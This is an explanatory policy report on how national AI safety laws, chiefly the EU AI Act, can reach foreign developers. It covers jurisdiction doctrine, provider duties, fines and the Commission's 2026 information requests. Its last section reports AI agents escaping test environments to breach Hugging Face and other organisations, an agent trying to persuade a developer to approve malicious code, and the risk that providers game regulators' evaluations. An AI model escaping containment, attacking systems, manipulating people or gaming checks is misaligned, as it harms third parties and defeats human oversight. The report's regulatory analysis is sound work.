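# Extending National AI Safety Rules to Foreign and Offshore Developers

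## Why national AI safety rules stop at the border, and what can carry them further

AI safety laws place duties on the companies that develop the most capable AI models, often called frontier models. Examples include the European Union's AI Act, California's 2025 statute SB 53, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027. A jurisdiction's safety floor is the minimum its law requires of developers. Each floor is set by one legislature, but frontier models come from companies in a few countries and reach users almost everywhere. A government that wants a floor therefore has to deal with both foreign developers, which are established outside its jurisdiction, and offshore developers, which are firms of any origin that place their training, computers or legal seat in a permissive jurisdiction.

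### What a safety floor requires

The existing minimum requirements are similar. Four duties appear in both state laws, and *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) compares the European and American texts.

- A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk, review it every year, and post any material change within 30 days.
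- It must publish a transparency report before it deploys a new frontier model.
- It must report critical safety incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, or within 24 hours in both if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.
- Every quarter it must send officials a confidential summary of the risks from its own internal use of its models.

The EU's Code of Practice, which developers sign to show how they meet the AI Act, similarly calls for a safety framework, a detailed report on each model and reports of serious incidents.

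These rules mostly require developers to write things down and hand them over. Kwon and Casper point out that the two state laws ask for summaries rather than the underlying test data, and neither gives officials an independent way to check them. A government could fix this at home by sending inspectors, but it cannot send them to another country without permission. A minimum standard that relies on the developer's word is therefore even weaker when the developer is abroad.

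Often the law does not apply to the foreign developer. New York's act covers models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York state". *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of how governments could regulate AI models while they run, describes this as a general limit of domestic regimes, which bind a foreign provider only when it sells or operates in the territory. A fraudster in a third country can still use the model of a provider outside the law's reach against people in the regulating country.

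Countries without leading developers of their own have even fewer legal tools. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) counts 97 provisions in sector-specific rules. Only 25 apply to providers, and only four (three Singaporean, one British) cover evaluation of the general-purpose model itself. None of the four is enforceable. The enforceable sectoral rules apply to systems already in use at organisations the government supervises, which may have had no part in building the model.

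The EU's AI Act has a wider scope. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) says the Act applies to anyone who places an AI system or general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is established, and also where people use the output within the EU. This closes much of the gap for models on sale but does less about what happens before a sale.

### Harm in use, and harm before any sale

Some harms arise when a person uses a finished model, for instance to write malicious code or commit fraud. A state that bans the model, or allows it only on certain conditions, reduces its use at home. These restrictions don't stop users abroad with domestic targets, but they do address the activity that causes the harm.

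Other harms can occur even when a model has no customers. A thief can steal a model's parameters from a badly guarded data centre during training. A model under test can act on systems outside the laboratory, as AI agents did in 2026 when they attacked outside organisations. Internal use is also dangerous, because developers often run versions for their staff with the safeguards removed. Kwon and Casper describe "helpful-only" models that comply with any request, and internal systems that can execute code and launch training runs. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) argues that the most advanced future systems will be used first inside the companies that develop them. If that is right, most product law will not yet apply when these systems are at their most novel.

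A sales ban can prevent part of this second kind of harm. It takes away revenue, which may make a dangerous project less attractive. The threat of a ban also lets a state demand good conduct during development. The EU Code, for example, asks signatories to assess risk "along the entire model lifecycle", which includes development. Both effects depend on the developer wanting to sell in that country. A company that means to use a model only for its own research, or that can do without one country's customers, loses little from a ban.

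Even when a developer wants to enter the regulator's market, the regulator learns little about a model before its release. Under the EU Code, the developer must submit the detailed report on a model when it places the model on the market. Kwon and Casper find that for a model kept inside the company, European officials mainly receive a high-level description of the company's processes and reports of serious incidents. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) treats it as an open question whether the AI Act covers such models at all. Kwon and Casper lean towards yes, because the Act counts supply "for own use" as putting a system into service. But their reading concerns internal use in the EU, and a foreign developer's internal use mostly happens elsewhere.

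### Making a rule and enforcing it

International law does not forbid a country from legislating about a laboratory on another continent, but the obstacle arises after the law is made. Lawyers divide a state's authority, or jurisdiction, into three powers, each subject to different limits. *The Restatement and the Law of Jurisdiction* (Ryngaert, 2021) defines them as the power to prescribe, adjudicate and enforce: to make law for persons, property or conduct; to apply that law, usually through courts; and to compel compliance.

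The classic authority for the difference is the *Lotus* judgment of the Permanent Court of International Justice in 1927. In August 1926 the French steamer Lotus struck and sank a Turkish collier in the Aegean, killing eight Turkish nationals. When the Lotus reached Constantinople, the Turkish authorities arrested its officer of the watch and tried him for manslaughter. France objected that only French courts could judge what a French officer had done aboard a French ship on the high seas. The court sided with Turkey. It held that a state may not exercise its power "in any form in the territory of another State" unless some rule permits it, but that within its own territory a state has wide discretion to apply its law to acts committed abroad. Here the effects of the act had fallen on a Turkish ship, which the court treated as Turkish territory.

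Turkey could act because the officer had come into port. The court added that a warship at the scene would have broken international law by sending one of its own officers aboard the foreign vessel to investigate. The same limit applies to a regulator who wants to enter a foreign data centre.

Since 1927, lawyers have come to expect a state to have a positive basis for regulating conduct abroad, beyond the absence of a rule against it. The Restatement (Fourth), an influential American summary of foreign relations law, requires a "genuine connection" between the state and what it regulates. Three connections matter most for AI developers.

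Territory is the least controversial basis for jurisdiction. A state may regulate people, property and conduct within its borders, including a data centre whose owner and tenants are all foreign.

Under the nationality principle, a state can make laws that apply to its own nationals abroad. An annex on extraterritorial jurisdiction in the UN International Law Commission's 2006 report applies this principle to corporations as well as individuals. A state can therefore still legislate for a company that moves its computers overseas, but may lose that power if the company moves its legal seat.

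The effects doctrine covers conduct abroad that has a substantial effect at home. It is the natural basis for a rule about how a foreign laboratory trains or secures its models, but also the basis most open to dispute. The Commission records that American use of the doctrine in competition law met international opposition, although Germany, South Korea and others later adopted competition laws of similar reach. The reaction was sharper in 1996, when the United States passed the Helms-Burton Act and the D'Amato-Kennedy Act, sanctions laws aimed partly at foreign companies' dealings with third countries. Several governments responded to the Helms-Burton Act with blocking statutes, which forbid firms on their soil to comply with the foreign measure.

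Ryngaert complains that the Restatement does not define how strong the connection must be, and asks whether a foreign bank falls under American law merely because its dollar payments clear through accounts in the United States. A developer whose only tie to a country is that somebody there used its model's output could raise a similar objection, but the objection would not be very convincing from a developer with paying customers there. *Becoming Suspicious Across Borders* (2026), a paper on financial surveillance, lists access to domestic markets among the usual grounds for rules that reach abroad. A condition on sales also has a clear territorial basis, since the sale takes place in the regulating country.

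A foreign developer might also object that its own government already regulates it, an argument with a weak record in court. In Hartford Fire (1993), as Ryngaert recounts, the US Supreme Court applied American competition law to London reinsurers even though Britain already regulated them. The EU's Court of Justice had also rejected appeals to restraint in its 1988 Wood Pulp judgment. Ryngaert accepts that no customary rule obliges states to weigh one another's interests case by case, but he thinks broader principles, such as proportionality and non-intervention, should restrain them.

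This argument about prescription does not change the rule on enforcement. The Commission, citing *Lotus*, writes that states may not enforce their laws in another state's territory without its consent. That bars a regulator from searching an office or seizing servers there, even if the law behind the order is well founded. Some national courts have held, in cases over material on the internet, that a state can have jurisdiction even when it is unable to enforce its laws. Such a ruling is valid in the state that issued it but has little effect on a company that keeps nothing there.

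### Where a state has leverage

A state can therefore extend a rule beyond its border by using something within its reach that the developer needs or values, or by getting another government's consent. There are five ways to do this.

- Customers: a state can forbid sales to buyers at home unless the developer meets its safety duties, which is a market-access condition.
- Local assets and staff: a state can fine a subsidiary, seize property and question employees who are within its borders.
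- Chips: a state whose companies supply advanced AI chips can refuse to let them ship to a developer that does not accept safety duties.
- Cloud services: a state can require the companies that rent out computing power to turn away customers who fall short of the floor.
- Agreements with the home government: a developer's own state can let foreign inspectors in, share what it knows or enforce the duties itself.

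Input conditions are duties attached to something the developer needs, such as chips or cloud services, and enforced through its supplier. They can take effect before a model exists, so they address harms from training and internal use better than a sales condition does.

The developer's home government may have a legal duty to act. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that a state must address threats to life that arise in its territory and cross into others, and that AI development can be such a threat. It cites the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, which found that states can be held responsible for significant environmental damage abroad from activities under their control. The paper itself extends this reasoning to AI. If the argument holds, it gives other states grounds for complaint against a negligent home government, but not a means to compel the developer.

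### One developer, three countries

Suppose a company has its legal seat and its engineers in country A and trains its models there in its own data centre. It rents computers in country B to run the finished models and sells subscriptions in country C.

State A can enforce nearly any requirement, because it has jurisdiction through both territory and nationality, and the people, machines and records are within reach of its police and courts. It can enter the data centre, halt a training run or order tests before any release. But it may have no minimum safety rules, or may not want to enforce them, and an offshore developer may have chosen A because it lacks such rules.

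B has power over the rented machines and their owner. It can order the cloud company to identify the tenant, keep logs or cut off service, but it cannot summon the engineers from A or inspect how the model was trained. If the developer finds B's demands too heavy, it can rent machines in another country. *Beyond Training* warns that a determined actor can move where it runs its models rather than comply.

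C can set terms for its own market. It can require a risk framework, test results and incident reports, and can also set rules for how the company guards its models during training in A. If the company has an office or a bank account in C, C can collect a fine. But C cannot send an inspector to A to check whether the documents are accurate. If the company ignores C and keeps no assets there, C's last resort is to block the product from its market.

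Suppose that a model under test in A breaks into a hospital's network in C. The damage occurs in C, so C may apply its criminal law, much as Turkey did. But the engineers are in A, so C can enforce that law only if they travel, the company has property in C, or A cooperates. A ban on sales would punish the company afterwards but would not have stopped the test.

The three countries' powers also overlap. Transnational Litigation Blog's *A Primer on Extraterritoriality* notes that several states often have authority over the same conduct and that customary international law has no rule for which of them takes priority. If C demands training records that A forbids the company to send abroad, the company must disobey one of them or leave C's market.

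Finally, suppose A adopts a strict floor and the company moves its training to country D, which has none. This is called leakage, the movement of regulated activity to places with weaker rules, which reduces the effect of the stricter rules. How often it happens is an empirical question. The move would put the data centre out of reach of A's inspectors. As long as the company kept its seat in A, though, A could still legislate for it and punish it through whatever stayed behind. The move would hardly affect C, because C's conditions attach to the sale and the customers have not moved.

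## What the EU AI Act requires of model developers outside the EU

Under its AI Act, the EU is in the position of country C. The Act's duties for general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, depend on where a company supplies the model.

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025. The European Commission, the EU's executive, supervises compliance through its AI Office and has had the power to fine developers since 2 August 2026. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models already on the market before August 2025 into compliance. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028 but did not change these dates.

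### What counts as supplying a model in the EU

Article 2(1)(a) applies the Act to providers that place a general-purpose model on the EU market, whether they are based "within the Union or in a third country". The Act's reach therefore depends largely on what "provider" and "placing on the market" mean. The European Commission interprets both terms in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

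A provider is a company or other body that develops a model, or has one developed for it, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark. Placing a model on the market means first supplying it for distribution or use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, even if it is free.

As a rough test, the Commission considers a model general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP, or individual calculations) and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A model that passes this test but can do only one narrow task, such as transcribing speech, is not general-purpose.

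These definitions cover the common ways of offering a model.

- **API:** An application programming interface lets other companies' software send requests to the model. It counts once the developer makes it available in the EU.
- **Website or app:** A chatbot on a website or in an app store counts too. If the developer built the chatbot on its own model, it owes the duties for models in addition to any duties for the finished product.
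- **Download:** Uploading a model to a public repository counts if the repository offers it for download in the EU. The developer is the provider even when another company runs the repository.
- **Another company's product:** A developer that supplies its model to a company in the EU market is the model's provider. The company that builds the model into a product answers for the product.

Some internal uses count as well, if they are essential to a service for others or affect people's rights in the EU.

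The Act's separate clause on output used in the EU covers only AI systems, the finished products built on models, according to the text of Article 2 reproduced by Better Regulation. The Act's duties for models therefore don't apply to a foreign laboratory that supplies no model in the EU just because someone in the EU reads text its model generated.

### When a downstream company brings the model in

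A developer's model can be sold in the EU even if the developer has no dealings there. Suppose a laboratory in country A licenses its model to a software company in country B, which builds it into an accounting program and sells the program in Germany. The European Commission considers the model to be on the EU market as soon as the program is. The laboratory is the model's provider and must meet a provider's duties, even though its only customer is in B.

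The laboratory can avoid this by ruling out distribution and use in the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way", including use inside other companies' products. The software company then becomes the model's provider.

This rule ensures that someone is responsible for every model on sale by assigning responsibility to the company that chose to enter the EU market. But that company did not train the model, and would have to document a training process it may know little about. If the model carries systemic risk, the company would also have to evaluate and secure it, though it can protect only its own copy of the parameters, not the laboratory's data centre in A. Without the laboratory's help, the company may have to choose another model or stay out of the EU.

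The laboratory avoids the duties by including an exclusion in its licence. The Commission gives no example of wording that would be clear enough, and does not say whether a developer can rely on an exclusion it makes no effort to enforce.

Under the Commission's usual threshold, a company that modifies a foreign model becomes a provider too only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. For a model trained with 6 × 10^25 FLOP, that is more than 2 × 10^25 FLOP, and the Commission accepts that few modifications are currently so big. If a European start-up adapts a foreign model with modest extra training, the original developer normally remains the provider.

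### What the provider must do

Articles 53 to 55 set out the duties, which vary with the model's risk and licence. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains them in plain terms. A provider based outside the EU has the following duties.

| Duty | Ordinary model | Open-source model without systemic risk | Model with systemic risk, open or closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the AI Office | Yes | No | Yes |
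| Documentation for companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Policy to comply with EU copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Authorised representative in the EU | Yes | No | Yes |
| Evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity | No | No | Yes |

The technical documentation covers the model's architecture, training process, data, computing resources and energy consumption. The provider has to give it to the AI Office only on request, so for an ordinary model, officials may see little more than the public summary of the training content.

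Article 55, in the last row, comes closest to setting a minimum safety standard. The provider must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art tools and conduct adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. The provider must also assess and reduce systemic risks, including those that arise during development. It must report serious incidents without undue delay and protect both the model and its physical infrastructure. The European Commission counts it as a serious incident if someone steals a model's parameters or if the model itself copies them out.

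In the Commission's view, the developer of a model sold in the EU must assess and reduce risk from the start of the main training run, which foreign developers usually carry out abroad.

### The computing threshold

The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it takes more than 10^25 FLOP in total, a hundred times the figure in the Commission's test for general-purpose models. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching this threshold or learning that it will. Because developers plan their computing in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the main training run starts. The Commission can therefore learn of a large run abroad before it ends, if the developer intends to sell in the EU. The notice mainly contains the estimate and the method behind it, so officials learn little from it about what the model can do.

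The provider may argue that its model poses no systemic risk, for example because it is not among the most advanced. The provider bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission considers the argument. The Commission will not accept safeguards as evidence that a model poses no systemic risk, since a model that needs them still poses the risk.

Developers must count the computing used to generate synthetic training data toward the threshold, unless that data is publicly accessible. When a developer trains a model to imitate a "parent" model, a technique called distillation, the computing used to train the parent does not count. A distilled model can therefore be highly capable and still fall below the threshold. The Commission can designate such a model as having systemic risk if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models, but the extra duties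 then begin only when the Commission informs the provider.

### The Code of Practice

Articles 53 and 55 are written in general terms. The voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, turns them into specific measures. Its Transparency and Copyright chapters correspond to Article 53, and its Safety and Security chapter to Article 55.

*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) listed 21 signatories to the whole Code in September 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Baidu were not on the list. Meta had refused to sign because it said the Code restricts innovation, according to Newswav's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*. An earlier version of the Commission's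 list had 28 names, but none of those no longer listed was a leading developer.

If a company signs the Code, the European Commission will focus its supervision on whether the company keeps to it, and may reduce a fine because of commitments the company has carried out. A company that does not sign must explain how its own measures meet the Act, for instance by comparing them with the Code's, and can expect more requests for information and for access to its models. This gives a foreign developer some reason to sign, but one that already ignores the Act's duties has little to fear from extra requests.

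The Commission cannot make the Code compulsory. The original Act let it give a code general validity throughout the EU by adopting a further legal act. The Digital Omnibus removed that power, and according to its preamble, the codes have limited legal effect and create no presumption that a company complies. Meta and DeepSeek must still obey Articles 53 and 55 for any model these cover, but the Commission would have to show a breach of the Act itself, not just a departure from the Code.

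### The authorised representative

A provider from outside the EU must appoint, in writing, an authorised representative established in the EU before it places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 54 Authorised Representatives of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* lists four tasks that the Act gives the representative.

1. It verifies that the provider has drawn up the technical documentation and fulfilled its duties under Article 53 and, where it applies, Article 55.
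2. It keeps a copy of the documentation for ten years after the model enters the market, along with the provider's contact details.
3. It gives the AI Office the information needed to demonstrate compliance, when the Office makes a reasoned request.
4. It cooperates with the authorities in any action they take over the model.

The AI Office may deal with the representative as well as, or instead of, the provider. A representative that has reason to think the provider is breaking the Act must end its mandate and immediately tell the AI Office why.

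Providers of open-source models without systemic risk do not need a representative. The European Commission interprets this exemption narrowly. To qualify, the developer must publish the model's parameters, its architecture and information on its use, under a licence that lets anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute it. Licences that limit use to research or require a separate agreement from companies with many users do not qualify. The exemption also does not apply if the developer charges for the model or offers it only through its own website with paid access or advertising.

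A licence that forbids use in the EU also seems to fail these conditions. If so, a company that brings such a model into the EU against the developer's wishes could not claim the exemption when it takes over the provider's duties.

The exemption leaves a gap in supervision. A foreign developer of a qualifying open model must still have a copyright policy and publish a training summary, but it does not need a representative in the EU whom the AI Office can contact if it does neither.

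When a closed-model provider has no office or money in the EU, its representative still gives the AI Office an address for letters, a copy of the documentation within the EU, and possibly a warning. The copy matters most if the provider stops replying, because officials can still request it from the representative. A warning could reveal a problem abroad that they had no other way to discover.

The authorised representative system depends heavily on the provider's honesty. Article 54 requires the provider to enable the representative to do its work, but gives the representative no power to search the provider's records or enter its laboratory. A provider can hide a failed safety test by leaving it out of the file. The representative also works under a mandate from the company it is supposed to check, and loses that client if it reports a breach. Once the representative resigns, the AI Office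 knows that something is wrong but no longer has a contact in the EU for that provider.

The Commission could not use Article 101 to make a provider's representative pay the provider's fine. That article, which covers fines related to general-purpose models, makes the provider liable and does not mention the representative.

### From requests to fines

The AI Office says it prefers informal cooperation and will take a staged approach. Its formal powers become more severe in the following order.

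1. **Information:** Under Article 91 the Commission can request documents and information from the provider.
2. **Evaluation:** Under Article 92 it can test the model itself, and the provider must give it access.
3. **Measures:** Under Article 93 it can request that the provider reduce a risk, restrict the model's supply, withdraw it from the market or recall it.
4. **Fines:** Under Article 101 it can fine a provider that breaks the Act's rules or fails to comply with any of these requests.

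None of these steps requires an official to travel abroad. A provider can send documents electronically and give evaluators remote access to its model. But the Commission then sees only the version that the provider chooses to connect. The Commission can fine a provider for giving a false answer to a request for information, but only if it discovers that the answer is false.

The Digital Omnibus gave the AI Office stronger powers over some finished products, such as a chatbot that a company builds on its own model. Officials may copy records, question staff and enter business premises, but only premises "located in the Union". If a company resists, the Office can impose payments of up to 5 percent of its average daily income or turnover for each day of delay. These powers concern the Act's rules for AI systems and do not extend to a model developer's duties under Articles 53 and 55.

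### A fine of 600 million euros, and how to collect it

The European Commission's *Article 101* page gives the maximum fine as 3 percent of the provider's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. To impose a fine, the Commission must find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently.

The maximum fine is 3 percent of a provider's turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. A provider with a turnover of 20 billion euros could therefore be fined up to 600 million euros. The fixed amount matters only for companies with a turnover below 500 million euros. A start-up with a turnover of 100 million euros could be fined up to 15 million euros, or 15 percent of its turnover.

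The actual fine may be much lower. The Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the breach, and take account of commitments under the Code of Practice. Before it decides, it has to send the provider its preliminary findings and hear the reply. The Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

If the Commission imposes the full 600 million and the company refuses to pay, the decision can be enforced through the civil procedures of the member states under Article 299 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. If the company has a bank account in Frankfurt or an office building in Dublin, the authorities there can seize it.

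If a developer owns nothing in the EU, the Commission could look for money that people or companies there owe it, such as unpaid invoices to European customers or revenue that an app store has not yet passed on. National law would determine whether the Commission could seize those debts. A developer with large business customers may be owed a lot at any given time, while one that gives its model away may be owed nothing.

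The Commission would need the help of a foreign court or government to collect a fine outside the EU. Courts have traditionally refused to collect another state's penalties, and Article 101 of the AI Act cannot oblige foreign courts to collect the EU's. A treaty with the developer's home country could change this, but the Act does not create one.

A company with no EU assets will therefore weigh the fine against the value of staying in the market. If it earns 4 billion euros a year from EU customers, paying a fine of 600 million may well be cheaper than leaving. If it earns 200 million, the fine equals three years of EU sales, and the company may prefer to leave.

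The provider might also keep offering the model from abroad without paying the fine. The Commission could then request under Article 93 that the provider withdraw the model, but that request would go to the same company that had already ignored the fine. It would have little effect without the cooperation of companies within the EU's reach that distribute the model, such as app stores and cloud platforms.

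## The EU's first enforcement steps against American and Chinese developers

The Commission first used its powers over model developers about three weeks after they took effect on 2 August 2026. By early December it had sent two rounds of questions. There appears to be no public report up to then of the Commission fining a provider, restricting a model or forcing an evaluation.

### Agents that left their tests

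The questions followed a series of accidents in testing. In July, AI agents running on OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Two models produced more than 700 agents that joined the attack, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) quotes OpenAI's technical report, which found that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role.

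On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its Claude models had breached real organisations during cybersecurity tests. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) attributes this to a configuration mistake that left supposedly isolated test environments connected to the internet. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) describes a similar case, which Google announced in September. A Gemini model had entered three companies' systems after guessing credentials that it took to be part of the exercise.

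Outside organizations sometimes test a developer's models. Wright (2026), in *AI Round-Up*, describes an incident at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates models. Agents there took 19 unsanctioned actions in July, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of them. In the most serious, an agent tried to persuade a developer to approve malicious code in a real open-source project. A rule about how Anthropic runs its own laboratory would not have prevented that.

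Officials said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had told the Commission about their incidents before the incidents became public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. One official left open whether the Commission would follow up formally.

### The requests of August 2026

The AI Office sent its first requests for information within a month, though sources disagree about the day. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August, as does Wright. A legal commentary on Mondaq gives 29 August. The earlier date is more likely because Mätzler's firm represents model providers and 29 August was a Saturday.

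The requests covered two subjects.

- **Safety and security:** The AI Office asked how developers protect their models, whether they let independent experts test them, and how they monitor models already on the market.
- **Training data and copyright:** It asked other companies for the public summary of training content that the Act requires, and for an account of how they comply with EU copyright law. These companies had not published a summary or taken part in informal talks with the AI Office.

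Mondaq counts more than 30 companies in the copyright group alone. *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, an AFP article in The New Indian Express, gives "over 30" as the number of requests on all subjects, so it is unclear how many developers received the safety questions.

The Commission did not publish a list of recipients. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said on 9 October that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026). Euronews identified two of the recipients as OpenAI and Anthropic (*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026).

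Virkkunen's description suggests that Chinese developers received questions too. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) had named DeepSeek among the companies the AI Office would monitor. But the Commission has not publicly confirmed that any Chinese developer received questions, so the known enforcement steps involve American companies.

Mätzler reports that the letters were titled "Simple request for information". Under the Act's separate rules for AI systems, a company may decline to answer a simple request. But according to Mondaq, the Commission can fine model providers up to the Act's usual maximum for ignoring a request or giving a false or incomplete answer.

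### What the answers show

Virkkunen told Portuguese journalists in November that all the leading companies had replied to the safety questions, according to DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*. The Commission can therefore get written answers from major developers abroad without visiting their offices. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier told AFP that the rules had forced providers to hand over information, but he declined to give details.

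The replies are weak evidence that the new powers caused the companies to respond. OpenAI and Anthropic had both signed the Code of Practice and had briefed the Commission before it could fine them, so they might well have answered a non-binding request.

The companies that received the copyright questions are a better test, because they had already passed up the chance to cooperate informally. Virkkunen's remark was about the leading developers and the safety questions, so it does not show whether these companies replied. Some may develop open models and have no representative in the EU to answer for them.

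The answers from OpenAI and Anthropic did not satisfy the Commission either. On 6 November the AI Office sent both companies more questions, asking how many incidents there had been, which had occurred in Europe, which models were involved and what the companies had changed since. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

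Virkkunen told ECO that the Commission needed a second round because, although both companies had reported incidents, it still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies are sometimes unaware of what their own agents are doing.

The Commission has also admitted that OpenAI failed to report an incident from May, in which its models left a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public repository of software packages. Soares writes that the Act required a report. A company can report only the incidents it notices, so the Commission would miss some incidents abroad even if every developer obeyed the rule.

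Euronews described the Commission in October as investigating the two companies, but Virkkunen said in November that requests for information always come first and that the Commission could open investigations later. That same month, several civil-society groups and two members of the European Parliament wrote to EU leaders, urging them to follow the requests with evaluations, removal from the market and fines. The letter, which Uuk summarises, suggests that none of these steps had yet happened.

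### Does the Act cover a model that nobody has sold?

The AI Act is probably a bigger obstacle to EU action over the escapes than international law. Harm on its own territory gives the EU a basis for jurisdiction, as in the *Lotus* case, but the Act might not use that basis. Its duties for models depend on placing a model on the market, and it exempts research, testing and development.

A Commission official explained the Commission's position to Euronews anonymously, and Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reproduces the remarks. "We won't enforce in the testing phase," the official said, but the Act "becomes enforceable" if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The official considered the Hugging Face attack such a case, and Euronews noted that it had affected customers in the EU. The Commission compares the event to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

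Regnier similarly told AFP that the Commission can enforce the Act against any provider "starting from the testing phase" if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market.

Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, disagrees. He told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He thinks it is a stretch to say that a developer has put an agent into service when the agent escapes during development. He has a good argument based on the Act's wording, because a developer places a model on the market by supplying it, and OpenAI did not supply anything to Hugging Face by failing to contain its agents.

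Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, is less certain. He told Soares there is no clear consensus on the AI Office's powers over models still in testing, because the Act is product legislation.

Andrš argues that the Act may cover models that are never released to the public. She is especially concerned with AI systems that help to build their successors, since developers often use these internally. Kwon and Casper similarly point out that the Act counts supply for a company's own use as putting a system into service. The argument seems strongest when a developer regularly uses a model for work, such as writing code for its staff. It helps the Commission less when the developer was only testing the model, as in the Hugging Face case.

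The developer's legal duties depend on which model escaped. If the model was already on sale in the EU, its provider had to meet the duties in Article 55 before the test began, and the escape is evidence of how well it was meeting them. If the developer was preparing the model for sale, the Commission can point to its guidelines, which require risk assessment from the start of the main training run. The hardest case is a research model that the company never meant to sell, and this kind of model had the broadest role at Hugging Face.

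It is also hard to see which rule the developer broke if the duties begin only when a model escapes, because the developer then had no duty under the Act to contain it beforehand. The Commission told Soares that the duties apply throughout a model's life. On that reading there is an earlier breach to punish, but the Commission must then explain why the exemption for testing does not apply.

Some of the Act's supporters doubt that it covers testing. Brando Benifei, Parliament's lead negotiator on the Act, told Soares that the AI Office can demand access to models, require safeguards and recall dangerous models placed on the EU market. Yet he and three other members of Parliament warned of "legislative gaps" and said current rules do not apply to research, testing or development. The two statements are compatible if the Office's powers cover only models on the market.

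Even if the Commission is right about the law, its strongest penalty, taking a model off the market, does not suit models that were never on it. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, points out that a provider can also say it has shut down the offending model and now uses another. He suggests that regulators check whether companies have kept their promises under the Code of Practice. OpenAI and Anthropic both promised to reassess risks after serious incidents and to add safeguards where needed. Checking those promises would let the Commission examine the companies' conduct without first settling the argument about testing, but only because both chose to sign the code.

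The EU's Court of Justice could settle the argument if a case reached it, for example through a developer's challenge to a fine.

### Staff, access and American pressure

The AI Office is small for this work. Its model evaluation unit has 36 staff, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). AFP puts the whole Office at about 125 staff, while Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* puts it at 140, of whom 40 work on AI safety.

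The Commission has responded by recruiting. AP reported in July that the AI Office would gain 38 people, and Mätzler notes that it has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing. It can also consult a panel of 60 independent experts. The panel held a special meeting on 9 October about incidents in which developers lost control of models, according to the Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* page. Benifei and Pandit say the Office needs more people and expertise.

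A small team can send questions to dozens of companies, but checking the answers takes far more work. The civil-society letter criticizes the EU's most demanding duties for relying on what providers declare about themselves. It calls for the EU to build the capacity to verify such claims, including how much computing power a company used and how its models performed in evaluations.

To verify the results of an evaluation, officials need access to the model. Virkkunen said before August that access would become mandatory, where necessary, once the new powers began. But even a willing provider may be unable to give access. The EU had to wait months to test Anthropic's Mythos model following American export control orders, AFP reports, and an EU official admitted that this could happen again. If the American government forbids an American company from giving the access that the Commission demands,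 the Commission could threaten a fine, but the American government has far more power over the company.

A provider that can monitor the Commission's tests as they run might also adjust its model to do well in them. The Commission's draft rules on evaluations would let it require providers to switch off logging that could track the tests, a provision that the Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, welcomed. This would make cheating harder, though the provider would still control the connection.

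Enforcement also risks American retaliation. Large EU antitrust fines on American technology companies had already annoyed President Trump by July, AP reported, and a large penalty on OpenAI or Anthropic under the AI Act could provoke him too.

The Commission insists that its rules are adequate, but this does not show whether it would risk such a dispute. Its main response has been diplomatic. Virkkunen has said Brussels is pursuing global AI rules through the G7, the G20 and the UN. After the Democrats won control of Congress in November, Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, saw a chance to raise the subject with American lawmakers but expected slow progress, according to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises.

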